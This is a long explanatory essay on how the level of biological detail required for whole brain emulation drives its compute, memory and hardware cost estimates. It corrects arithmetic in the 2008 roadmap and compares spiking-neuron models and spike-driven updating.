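# How the Required Level of Biological Detail Drives Brain Emulation Cost Estimates

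## What brain emulation is and what level of detail means

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain as software. Researchers would scan the structure of one particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the worm or any other animal.

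Most of the vocabulary comes from two documents. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a technical roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what had changed since then. Neither team could settle how much of the brain's biology an emulation must include, and the cost depends heavily on the answer.

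Emulation and genetic enhancement (selecting or editing the DNA of future children) are two routes to more capable human minds. Sandberg and Bostrom list emulation as possibly "a radical new form of human enhancement", and according to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an emulated person could raise their own intelligence by self-modification. Anyone choosing between the two routes has to compare their costs and know how uncertain each estimate is.

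### The parts of a brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another across roughly 170 trillion contact points called synapses. A typical neuron receives signals on branching fibres, its dendrites, and sends them out along a single longer fibre, its axon. The membrane that encloses the cell has a small voltage across it. Ion channels, proteins that act as gates in the membrane, open and close to control the flow of charged atoms, which changes the voltage. Once the voltage passes a threshold, it rises sharply and falls back within a few milliseconds. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

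At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the next neuron, raising or lowering that neuron's voltage. The size of this voltage change is the strength of the synapse. Synapses strengthen or weaken with use, and long-term memory depends on those changes.

Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, alter how neurons respond to their inputs, which affects mood, learning and perception. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008, against about ten major neurotransmitters. Proteins carry out most of these processes, and a cell makes them by reading its genes, a process called gene expression. An ion channel opens in about a tenth of a millisecond, whereas gene expression changes over minutes to hours.

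### Emulation and simulation

Computer scientists use the word emulation for a program that reproduces the low-level workings of another machine. An emulator for an old computer copies what is in the memory and what the processor does with it. It leaves out the electric currents in the circuits, because they make no difference to anything the user cares about.

Zanichelli and colleagues define a brain simulation as a system that matches the original brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any internal process. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough to count as a simulation. But if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most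 likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, who also gave a strict version of it. Write x(t) for the state of a system at time t, I for its inputs and O for its outputs. The system follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

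O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. A simulation is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Taken literally, this definition excludes brains, because two nearly identical copies of a chaotic system soon diverge, and even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic. But brains keep working despite their noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something the original brain might have done.

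Neither test requires anyone to understand how a brain produces thought. They hypothesise that it is enough to have a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local update rules, which describe how each part changes from moment to moment in response to its surroundings. They concede that some theory is needed to recognise which data are relevant.

### The eleven levels

Level of detail means the smallest kind of biological thing that the model represents. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their list of levels from one that John Fiala presented at the workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous level and adds something finer.

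| Level | Plain name | Name in the 2008 list | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental modules | Computational module | Information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Averaged groups | Analog network population model | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
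| 4 | Spiking neurons | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrical compartments | Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents, ion channels and ion concentrations within each cell |
| 6 | Small molecules | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteins and genes | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression levels |
| 8 | Protein assemblies | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger units |
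| 9 | Protein locations | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Single molecules | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum effects | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Most level 4 models use point neurons, which have no spatial extent. A point neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the sum passes a threshold. A level 5 model divides each neuron into compartments, which are short stretches of dendrite or axon that each have a single voltage. This lets the model represent calculations within the branches of one cell.

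Emulation at higher-numbered levels requires far more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. To build at level 1, a modeller would have to know what every brain region computes, which nobody does, whereas physicists already know the mechanics of molecules well. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on levels 4 to 6, the range that most workshop participants favoured in an informal poll.

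A single ladder of detail levels cannot capture every modeling choice, though. It leaves out glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons and exchange chemical signals with them. Adding glia gives a model more cells but not a finer level of detail. A model might also use different levels for different parts of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, the treatment of neuromodulation and the detail of each neuron. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the target brain's neurons. Two cost estimates may therefore share a level number but describe rather different models.

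### What would count as success

How deep a model must go depends partly on what people want from it. Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible goals in a rough order:

- *Parts list*: an inventory of all objects of a given size, with their properties and interactions.
- *Complete scan*: a high-resolution three-dimensional image of an entire brain.
- *Brain database*: the parts list joined to the scan, so that every object in the tissue has a counterpart in the model.
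- *Functional brain emulation*: a running model that shows a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state.
- *Species generic brain emulation*: a model with the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species.
- *Individual brain emulation*: a model whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other, and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills.

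They add goals concerning social roles, consciousness and personal identity, but mostly set these aside as too poorly understood. The parts list, the scan and the database are milestones that do not yet emulate anything.

The biological detail an emulation needs depends on its goal and on how long it must run. A model whose synapses cannot change might pass as a functional brain emulation, but it could not be a species generic one because it would form no new long-term memories. Sandberg and Bostrom compare it to a severely confused mind with amnesia. New neurons take more than a week to appear, so a model that must behave faithfully for only a few days can probably leave them out.

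The individual goal is the most contentious of these, because what makes a person distinctive may depend on features that a generic model does not need to get right. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey paper on preserving people for possible later revival, records many disagreements over how much scanning detail personal identity requires. Practitioners in that field usually respond by preserving as much molecular structure as possible and leaving the question to the future. They can do this because they do not have to scan or compute what they preserve, whereas anyone estimating the cost of an emulation has to choose a level of detail.

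### Scale separation

A level 4 model leaves out everything that first appears at level 5 or deeper. This works only where there is scale separation, meaning that a summary can replace fine-scale events without changing behaviour at the larger scale. NECSI's *Separation of scales*, an explainer on complex systems, uses the Earth as an example. Anyone calculating its orbit can treat the planet as a point, because almost nothing that happens on its surface affects the orbit.

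Sandberg and Bostrom use a laser to make the same point. Inside it, atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, producing patterns of light, called laser modes, that grow and decay. Physicists can accurately predict this growth and decay from equations about the modes, without tracking individual atoms.

Turbulent fluid is their counter-example, because it contains eddies of many sizes, with no gap between the large and the small. A modeller might drop every eddy narrower than a centimetre and make the fluid slightly more viscous to compensate. *Mode elimination taking the phases into account* (2023), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, quotes Batchelor's objection that this kind of shortcut is plausible enough for small eddies but does not suit the mutual action of eddies of similar size. An eddy just under the cut-off pushes directly on one just over it, and added viscosity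 describes that push poorly. The comparison with lasers comes from Hillerbrand, whose later chapter, *Explanation Via Micro-reduction* (2015), examines the role of scale separation in quantitative models.

The notation from the strict definition helps to show what goes wrong in a brain model when separation is missing. Let x stand for the spikes and synaptic strengths of a level 4 model, and y for everything finer, such as the concentrations of molecules inside each synapse. The brain itself follows

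x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), y(t))

If y hardly varies, or x determines its value, or its effects look like random noise, a modeller can account for y in the rule and leave it out of the state. Otherwise, two brains with the same x but different y will behave differently, and no rule that uses x alone can be right for both. The modeller may still tune the model to fit a recording, but it will then match the outputs for the wrong reasons. This makes it a simulation rather than an emulation, and gives no reason to trust it in situations outside the recording.

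It is an open question where the brain might allow a cut-off. Sandberg and Bostrom think one could lie at the synapse, with a simple model of its effects on signals and strengths replacing its detailed chemistry. Another could lie between single molecules and concentrations. The second looks doubtful in the smallest structures, because the spines on which many synapses sit contain so few molecules of some kinds that chance events among them can change the outcome. However, a model may need only the statistics of those events. Experimenters have also changed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, which is evidence that small-scale events can affect behavior.

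When separation fails at one level, the modeller can model a deeper level, which makes y part of x and raises the cost. If separation failed at every practicable level, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge this and list the existence of a workable cut-off among their assumptions. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the choice of necessary details a central, unresolved question.

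### Three ways a detail can cost money

If a biological detail matters, including it can add to the cost of computing, scanning or research. If the model has to update the detail as it runs, the detail becomes a state variable, a quantity that the computer stores and recalculates at each time step, which adds to the computing cost. If a microscope has to read the detail from the particular brain being emulated, it adds to the scanning cost. If researchers have to learn it once, as a general rule, from tissue samples, it adds to the research cost.

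*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar division between scanning, which captures the state of one brain, and "functionalization", which means finding out the rules by which neurons compute and change. The essay predicts that finding the rules will be closer to a one-time expense for the whole field, arguing that most differences between people lie in their wiring. This is plausible but not certain. The essay acknowledges that people differ genetically and that laboratory work on the rules might need repeating for new individuals.

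The strength of a synapse differs from brain to brain, so the scan has to capture it. It also changes with experience, so the model has to keep updating it, using a rule that has to come from experiments. The route of a long axon matters mostly for the scan, since it doesn't change over a short run. A detailed model may have to track the momentary calcium level in a synapse, but the scan can probably leave it out. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that if such passing states were lost, the emulated person would lose only their memory of the time just before scanning.

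Research can also lower the cost of scanning by reducing what a scan must measure. Electron microscopes, the usual instruments for mapping synapses, show shapes but reveal little about molecules. For example, synapses that are silent because they lack a certain receptor look the same as active ones in electron micrographs. A scan must therefore either detect the receptor by another method or rely on structure-to-function inference, which means predicting how a neuron or synapse behaves from its preserved shape and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn the rules for this inference in small animals, where they can record activity and map structure in the same individual, and then apply them to larger brains.

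A single emulation can therefore need different levels of detail in the scan and in the running model. Gene expression is a level 7 detail, but a scan might measure it only to identify a neuron's type and so its likely electrical behaviour. The model could then run at level 4 or 5 without simulating gene expression. If long-term learning turns out to depend on genes switching on and off in ways that no simpler rule captures, the running model has to include gene expression as well.

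## How a level of detail becomes a compute and memory estimate

A computer runs a brain model by recalculating its state variables over and over. The speed it needs depends on how many things it has to update, how much arithmetic each update takes and how often the updates come:

FLOP/s = entities × operations per update × updates per second

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, and one such operation is roughly a single addition or multiplication. An entity is whatever a level of detail treats as its basic unit, such as a synapse, a compartment or a molecule. The rule for memory is similar, except that time drops out:

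bytes = entities × state variables per entity × bytes per state variable

In a toy network of 1,000 synapses, each synapse takes 10 operations to update, and the time step is one millisecond. Simulating one second therefore takes 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 operations, or 10 million. If each synapse has four state variables of one byte each, the network needs 4,000 bytes of memory. Halving the time step doubles the number of operations but doesn't change the memory needed.

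The first formula assumes that the model runs in real time, meaning one simulated second takes one second. A model that runs a thousand times slower needs a thousandth of the computing speed but the same amount of memory, and takes almost three years to simulate one day.

### The 2008 figures

Sandberg and Bostrom applied both rules to the human brain at each level of detail. Their two tables combine as follows, where a terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes:

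| Level | Entities to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | Printed FLOP/s | Memory (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Averaged groups | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrical compartments | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Small molecules | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
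| 7. Proteins and genes | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8. Protein assemblies | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Protein locations | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

They gave no computing figure for levels 1 and 2, where nobody knows how much arithmetic a module or region would take, or for level 11, which would need a quantum computer. They also left out the simulated body and surroundings, which they estimated would together take less than 10^15 FLOP/s. That is negligible compared with the brain model from level 4 onwards.

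Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the required compute by 1,000. The equations for voltages and ion channels take a hundred times more arithmetic than a simple synapse, and the time step shrinks from 1 millisecond to 0.1 milliseconds. The number of entities stays the same, because there are as many compartments as connections. The printed totals differ by a factor of 10,000, but the extra factor of ten is an arithmetic error.

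Between levels 5 and 8 the time step stays the same, but the compute and memory estimates rise because the model tracks more quantities: a hundred small molecules in each compartment at level 6, a thousand proteins and small molecules at level 7, and ten states for each protein at level 8. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that all of these are recalculated every 0.1 milliseconds. Much of the chemistry is far slower, so a program that updated the slower quantities less often could probably use less compute.

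Beyond level 8, shorter time steps raise the compute estimate more than additional state variables do. Level 9 needs ten times as many state variables as level 8 but a hundred times as many updates. Level 10 tracks 10,000 times more entities than level 9 and updates them a billion times more often, because molecules interact on a scale of femtoseconds (10^-15 seconds). From level 4 to level 10, the shorter time step adds twelve orders of magnitude to the compute estimate, the extra entities add ten, and the heavier arithmetic adds two.

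Moving from level 4 to level 5 increases the number of processors a project must buy far more than the memory it needs. Memory rises by a quarter, from 8,000 to 10,000 TB, while the printed computing demand rises 10,000-fold. Each level 4 connection takes eight bytes, four to record what it connects and four for its state. Each level 5 compartment takes ten bytes, one for each of its ten state variables.

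The memory figures are somewhat low. One byte can distinguish only 256 values, whereas ordinary 32-bit numbers take four bytes. A four-byte address can distinguish about 4.3 billion neurons, but a human brain has 86 billion, so each address needs a fifth byte unless the program uses a local numbering scheme. The level 5 entry also includes no memory for addresses. Correcting all of these would multiply the memory at either level by less than five.

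### Checking the arithmetic

Two of the computing entries do not add up as printed.

At level 4, the printed total is 10^18 FLOP/s, but 10^15 connections × 10 operations × 1,000 updates per second is 10^19. The printed total may still be the better estimate. With the more recent count of about 170 trillion synapses, the same calculation gives 1.7 × 10^18, and most of the other estimates for spiking models that Sandberg and Bostrom collected are lower still.

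The level 5 entry is harder to interpret. It specifies 10^3 "FLOPS per ms per compartment", which literally means a million operations per second for each compartment, or 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. The printed total of 10^22 FLOP/s follows only if each compartment needs 10^3 operations per 0.1-millisecond update. From level 6 onwards, though, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10^3 operations per state variable rather than per compartment. Applying that rule at level 5, with ten state variables per compartment, would give 10^23 FLOP/s.

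The number of compartments rises from 10^15 to 10^16 between levels 5 and 6, with no reason given. A finer division may well suit chemistry, since concentrations can differ over very short distances. If the number had stayed at 10^15, level 6 would need 10^24 FLOP/s and 100,000 TB of memory.

None of this changes the order of the levels, and a factor of ten is small against a total spread of 28 orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers "quite debatable" and reply that an extra order of magnitude delays an emulation by only about five years. That is a fair reply for a rough forecast of when emulation will arrive, but a much weaker one for comparing levels 4 and 5, the two that matter most for a near-term project. Depending on the reading, level 5 needs anywhere from 100 times (10^21 against 10^19) to 100,000 times (10^23 against 10^18) as much compute as level 4. An appendix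 to the same roadmap gives a separate estimate of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a model with compartments, which would leave hardly any gap between the two levels.

### From operations to dates

Sandberg and Bostrom turned these demands into dates by asking when $1 million would buy enough hardware. They fitted two exponential trends, with t as the year and speed in millions of FLOP/s (MFLOP/s):

Commodity computers: MFLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

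Supercomputers: MFLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

The commodity trend, based on decades of prices for off-the-shelf machines, gives a tenfold gain every 6.4 years. The supercomputer trend gives one every 3.7 years. Its growth rate comes from the TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations in the Linpack test. It starts from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million.

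Level 5 emulation requires 10^22 FLOP/s. Buying that much computing power for $1 million requires 10^10 MFLOP/s per dollar. The commodity formula reaches this level in 2068, which matches the printed table. The supercomputer formula reaches it in 2041, but the table lists 2033.

The printed supercomputer dates make sense only if $1 million already bought a Roadrunner in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom seem to have started from the machine's speed and forgotten to divide by its price, so the column really shows when $100 million would be enough. Applying their own formula moves each date back by between seven and eight years:

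| Level | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend, as printed | Supercomputer trend, for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 7 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
| 10 | 2201 | 2111 | 2119 |

For a $1 billion project, "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" subtracts 19 years from its dates for commodity computers and 11 from its dates for supercomputers. By these figures, a $1 billion machine could have run a level 5 emulation in 2022.

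The later dates also depend on the trends continuing for a very long time. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, who expected heat to limit massively parallel machines built with existing kinds of technology to between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. Level 5 already requires more than that. Sandberg and Bostrom respond that computing has changed its basic technology several times without breaking the trend. It is reasonable to assume this will continue for twenty years, but rather bold to assume it for a century.

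### How the price trends turned out

Eighteen years on, supercomputers have fallen far behind the projected trend. If the fastest machine had kept gaining a factor of ten every 3.7 years after Roadrunner, it would have reached nearly 10^20 FLOP/s by November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the actual leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs Linpack at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is a tenfold gain every five and a half years. The last machine on the list is even further behind. The roadmap's formula, once its printed units are corrected, predicts around 500 petaFLOP/s for that machine (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), but it actually reaches 2.9 petaFLOP/s.

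The Top500 list probably understates the computing power that money can buy, because the best chips now go into systems that aren't on it. Only 27 new systems joined the list in November 2026, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up processors and memory.

Prices are a better test because the dates depend on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, a tenfold gain takes 5.8 years, which is much closer to the commodity trend than to the supercomputer one. Growth has been similar over a longer period, with NVIDIA's GB300 chip giving about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. However, Epoch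 AI's measure covers peak speed in the number formats that AI uses, and a brain model might need others. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found similar growth in 16-bit and 32-bit speed, but measured it per chip, not per dollar.

The Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI processors (GPUs) that began shipping in August 2026, allows a more direct check. NVIDIA lists its peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as 9.36 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* puts the price at $5 million to $7.8 million. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein arrived at $9.1 million by adding up the parts, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*.

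Over that range of prices, a dollar buys between 1,000 and 1,900 MFLOP/s. For 2026, the commodity formula predicts about 2,300 and the supercomputer formula about 750,000. The commodity forecast was right to within a factor of about two over nearly two decades, and it is closer still after adjusting for inflation, since it is in 2007 dollars. The supercomputer forecast was too high by a factor of several hundred. If prices keep improving at Epoch AI's rate from Bernstein's figure, $1 million will buy level 5 in about 2067, a year before the date Sandberg and Bostrom published. Some of that agreement is luck, because the rack is about four times slower in 64-bit arithmetic, the format Linpack uses, and using that speed would make the date three or four years later.

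Their memory forecast was too optimistic. They expected memory per dollar to grow tenfold every 4.8 years, so that $1 million would buy the 8,000 TB needed for level 4 by 2019. Bernstein puts the rack's ordinary processor memory at about $800,000, and specifications reproduced by Wccftech list 54 TB of it. At that price, roughly $15 per gigabyte, 8,000 TB would cost $120 million. The faster memory attached to the GPUs cost about $16.60 per gigabyte in June 2026, and Bernstein expects $53 in 2027. A shortage that may pass explains part of the miss, but a 120-fold gap seven years after the forecast date is too large to blame on one bad year.

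### Levels 4, 5 and 7 on 2026 hardware

The same rack can turn each level into a machine with a price and a power supply. For level 5, the steps are:

1. Divide the demand by the speed of one rack: 10^22 ÷ (9.36 × 10^15) is about 1.07 million racks, or 77 million GPUs.
2. Convert racks to power. A rack draws 220 kilowatts, and Bernstein estimates that racks use about 78% of a site's electricity, so one gigawatt supports 3,557 of them. Level 5 would need 300 gigawatts.
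3. Convert power to money. Bernstein's estimate for a complete data centre, with its buildings, cooling and power equipment, is $47.3 billion per gigawatt, which brings level 5 to about $14 trillion.

Before doing the same for the other levels, it is worth checking whether the racks can hold the model, since each has only 20.7 TB of fast GPU memory. Whichever requirement needs more racks sets the cost:

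| | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing demand (FLOP/s) | 10^18 | 10^22 | 10^26 |
| Racks for the arithmetic, at peak speed | 107 | 1.07 million | 10.7 billion |
| Racks to hold the model in GPU memory | 386 | 483 | 483,000 |
| Power | 110 megawatts | 300,000 megawatts | 3 billion megawatts |
| Cost | $5 billion | $14 trillion | $140,000 trillion |
| Power, at a tenth of peak speed | 300 megawatts | 3 million megawatts | 30 billion megawatts |
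| Cost, at a tenth of peak speed | $14 billion | $140 trillion | $1.4 million trillion |

Level 4 fits in a single large data centre. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these GPUs and 12,000 TB of GPU memory, which would be more than enough to hold the model. That design has about 50% more racks per megawatt than Bernstein assumes, so power needs could be about a third lower than the table shows.

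Level 5 would need 77 million GPUs. Tom's Hardware estimates that NVIDIA would sell between 183,500 and 286,100 Rubin GPUs in its first full quarter of Rubin sales if it sold only complete racks. At that rate, supplying 77 million would take between 67 and 105 years. Level 7 would draw well over a hundred times as much power as humanity now uses from all sources, even if the hardware ran at peak speed.

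Real programs seldom run at peak speed, so the table includes two rows for a tenth of it. Linpack is a favorable test, on which LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500 (2026). The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for memory. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine at 22 petaFLOP/s on this test, 1% of its Linpack speed. El Capitan and Frontier, the next two machines in the Linpack ranking, also reach about 1% of their Linpack speeds.

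A brain model's level of detail affects whether computing speed or memory bandwidth limits it. A Rubin GPU can do about 130 trillion operations and read 22 trillion bytes per second, so it needs to do roughly six operations per byte to use its full computing speed. At level 4, a synapse needs ten operations on eight bytes, little more than one per byte, so the GPU's processors would be idle about four-fifths of the time. A level 5 compartment needs 1,000 operations on ten bytes, or 100 per byte, which is more than enough to keep them in use. Peak speed is therefore a less reliable basis for estimating the hardware needed at level 4 than at level 5, and the true gap between the two levels may be narrower than the gap in FLOP/s.

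Reading all 8,000 TB of a level 4 model every millisecond would take about 5,000 racks and $67 billion, over ten times the cost of storing it. But most neurons don't spike in any given millisecond, so a program that accesses a synapse only when a spike arrives can skip nearly all of those reads. The spikes must still travel between racks. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that memory size was growing much faster than memory speed, and suggested that emulations might need many small processors, each with its own memory. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reported that memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than raw processing speed, now limit simulations of mammalian brains.

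Better hardware or software could lower the cost of level 5 considerably. The Rubin GPU is about 30 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but only when multiplying large matrices. That speedup would cut the cost from $14 trillion to roughly $460 billion, though the equations for ion channels may not fit this form or tolerate the lower precision. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that custom-built machines might improve performance per dollar by 10 to 100 times. A hundredfold gain would bring level 5 down to $140 billion and level 7 to $1,400 trillion.

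Emulating a smaller brain is a more certain way to reduce the compute required. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so if compute scales with synapse count, a level 5 mouse emulation needs 10^19 FLOP/s. With hardware running at peak speed, that would require about 1,070 racks, 300 megawatts and $14 billion. The same machine could run a level 5 emulation of a human brain a thousand times slower than real time.

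## Spiking networks with simple neurons

The 2008 estimate for level 4 assumes the computer recalculates every synapse a thousand times a second. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive avoids most of that arithmetic, as well as saving memory reads.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual choice for large networks is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron with one state variable, its voltage V. It treats the cell membrane as a capacitor that stores charge and a resistor through which the charge leaks away:

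τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Here V_rest is the resting voltage, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage falls back to rest when the input stops. At each time step Δt, the program does the following:

1. It adds up the current from all the spikes that have just arrived.
2. It changes V by (Δt/τ) × (V_rest − V + R I).
3. It compares V with the threshold. If V has passed it, the program records a spike and sets V back to a reset value.
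4. It sends the spike to the neuron's targets, where it arrives after a delay that depends on the length of the axon.

Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts (mV), fires at −50 mV and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady input with R I = 30 mV raises the voltage by 1.5 mV in the first millisecond and by slightly less in each one after. The neuron fires after 22 one-millisecond steps, resets and starts again, which gives about 45 spikes per second. If R I were below 20 mV, the voltage would level off below the threshold and the neuron would never fire.

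This simple version cannot produce bursts of spikes, and its threshold never changes. Like any point neuron, it also leaves out whatever a neuron computes within its dendrites.

### Izhikevich's comparison and its critics

Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematical neuroscientist, proposed a model that produces a much wider range of firing patterns for little extra work. It has two state variables, the voltage v in millivolts and a slower recovery variable u, which restrains the neuron after it fires:

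dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 mV, the program sets v to c and adds d to u. A modeller can make the neuron fire steadily, burst or chatter by choosing the parameters a, b, c and d.

In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004), Izhikevich counted the operations needed to simulate one millisecond of several models. Integrate-and-fire took 5, his own model took 13, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model took 1,200. Hodgkin-Huxley explicitly describes ion channels opening and closing, which makes it a level 5 model even when the whole cell is a single compartment. On these figures, simulating ion channels takes about 90 times as many operations as imitating their effects well with Izhikevich's model.

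But Izhikevich used time steps of 1 ms for his own model and 0.1 ms for Hodgkin-Huxley, so the step size alone accounts for a factor of ten in the gap. The voltage in his model rises faster and faster as a spike approaches, so a long step can overshoot the cut-off and put the spike at the wrong time.

Skocik and Long (2014) found that when each model is run at the time step it needs for an accurate solution, Izhikevich's model and Hodgkin-Huxley require about the same amount of computation, and integrate-and-fire requires the least. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues (2019) also compared both computation and accuracy, and ranked Izhikevich's model as the most computationally demanding. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed this dispute and estimated that Izhikevich's model takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond when run coarsely and hundreds or thousands when run accurately.

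The ranking that applies to an emulation depends on how precisely it must time its spikes. A coarse time step may be enough if its timing errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, but nobody has established that they are for a whole brain.

### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

The dispute hardly affects the total if the program also recalculates every synapse at every step. A brain with 170 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons has about 2,000 synapses per neuron. At the roadmap's ten operations per synapse per millisecond, these require 20 million FLOP/s per neuron. The cell body adds 13,000 FLOP/s by Izhikevich's count for his own model, or 1.2 million for Hodgkin-Huxley, so synapses account for over 90% of the arithmetic with either model.

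Most of that work is avoidable, because a simple synapse doesn't need updating between spikes. The current from each spike fades at the same rate at every synapse of a given type, so the program can keep one running total per type for each target neuron. When a spike arrives, the program looks up the strength of the synapse and adds it to the total. Even a synapse that weakens with rapid use doesn't need updating between spikes, because its recovery follows a known curve. The program can store the time of the last spike and calculate the recovery when the next one arrives.

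With spike-driven updating, the cost of the synapses depends on the firing rate and no longer on the time step:

synaptic FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, neurons recorded in the human cortex and hippocampus often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at baseline, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during tasks. For 170 trillion synapses and ten operations per update, the formula gives:

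| When the program updates a synapse | FLOP/s for all synapses |
|---|---|
| Every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| Every millisecond | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| On each spike, at 20 spikes per second | 3.4 × 10^16 |
| On each spike, at 4 spikes per second | 6.8 × 10^15 |
| On each spike, at 0.5 spikes per second | 8.5 × 10^14 |

At 4 spikes per second, updating synapses only when spikes arrive takes 1/250 as much arithmetic as updating them every millisecond. The choice of neuron model then has a large effect on the total compute. All 86 billion cell bodies require 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s with integrate-and-fire models, but 10^17 FLOP/s with Hodgkin-Huxley models, or 15 times as much as the synapses.

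Zanichelli and colleagues note that in dense networks that fire rapidly, managing the queue of spikes can take as much computation as the method saves. They add that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their channels change continuously. A synapse would also need regular updates if its strength depended on chemistry that changed between spikes in ways no simple formula captures.

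### Matching the brain's performance

Joseph Carlsmith used a similar multiplication in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a widely cited estimate of how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. His mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce that performance. For signals between neurons, he assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 operations for each spike at each synapse. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s and multiplying the high values gives 10^17. These are also the limits of his overall range for the method.

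Using this and three other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. His central figure is a thousandth of the roadmap's level 4 total. Spike-driven updating at one spike per second would account for a gap of that size without any difference in biological assumptions.

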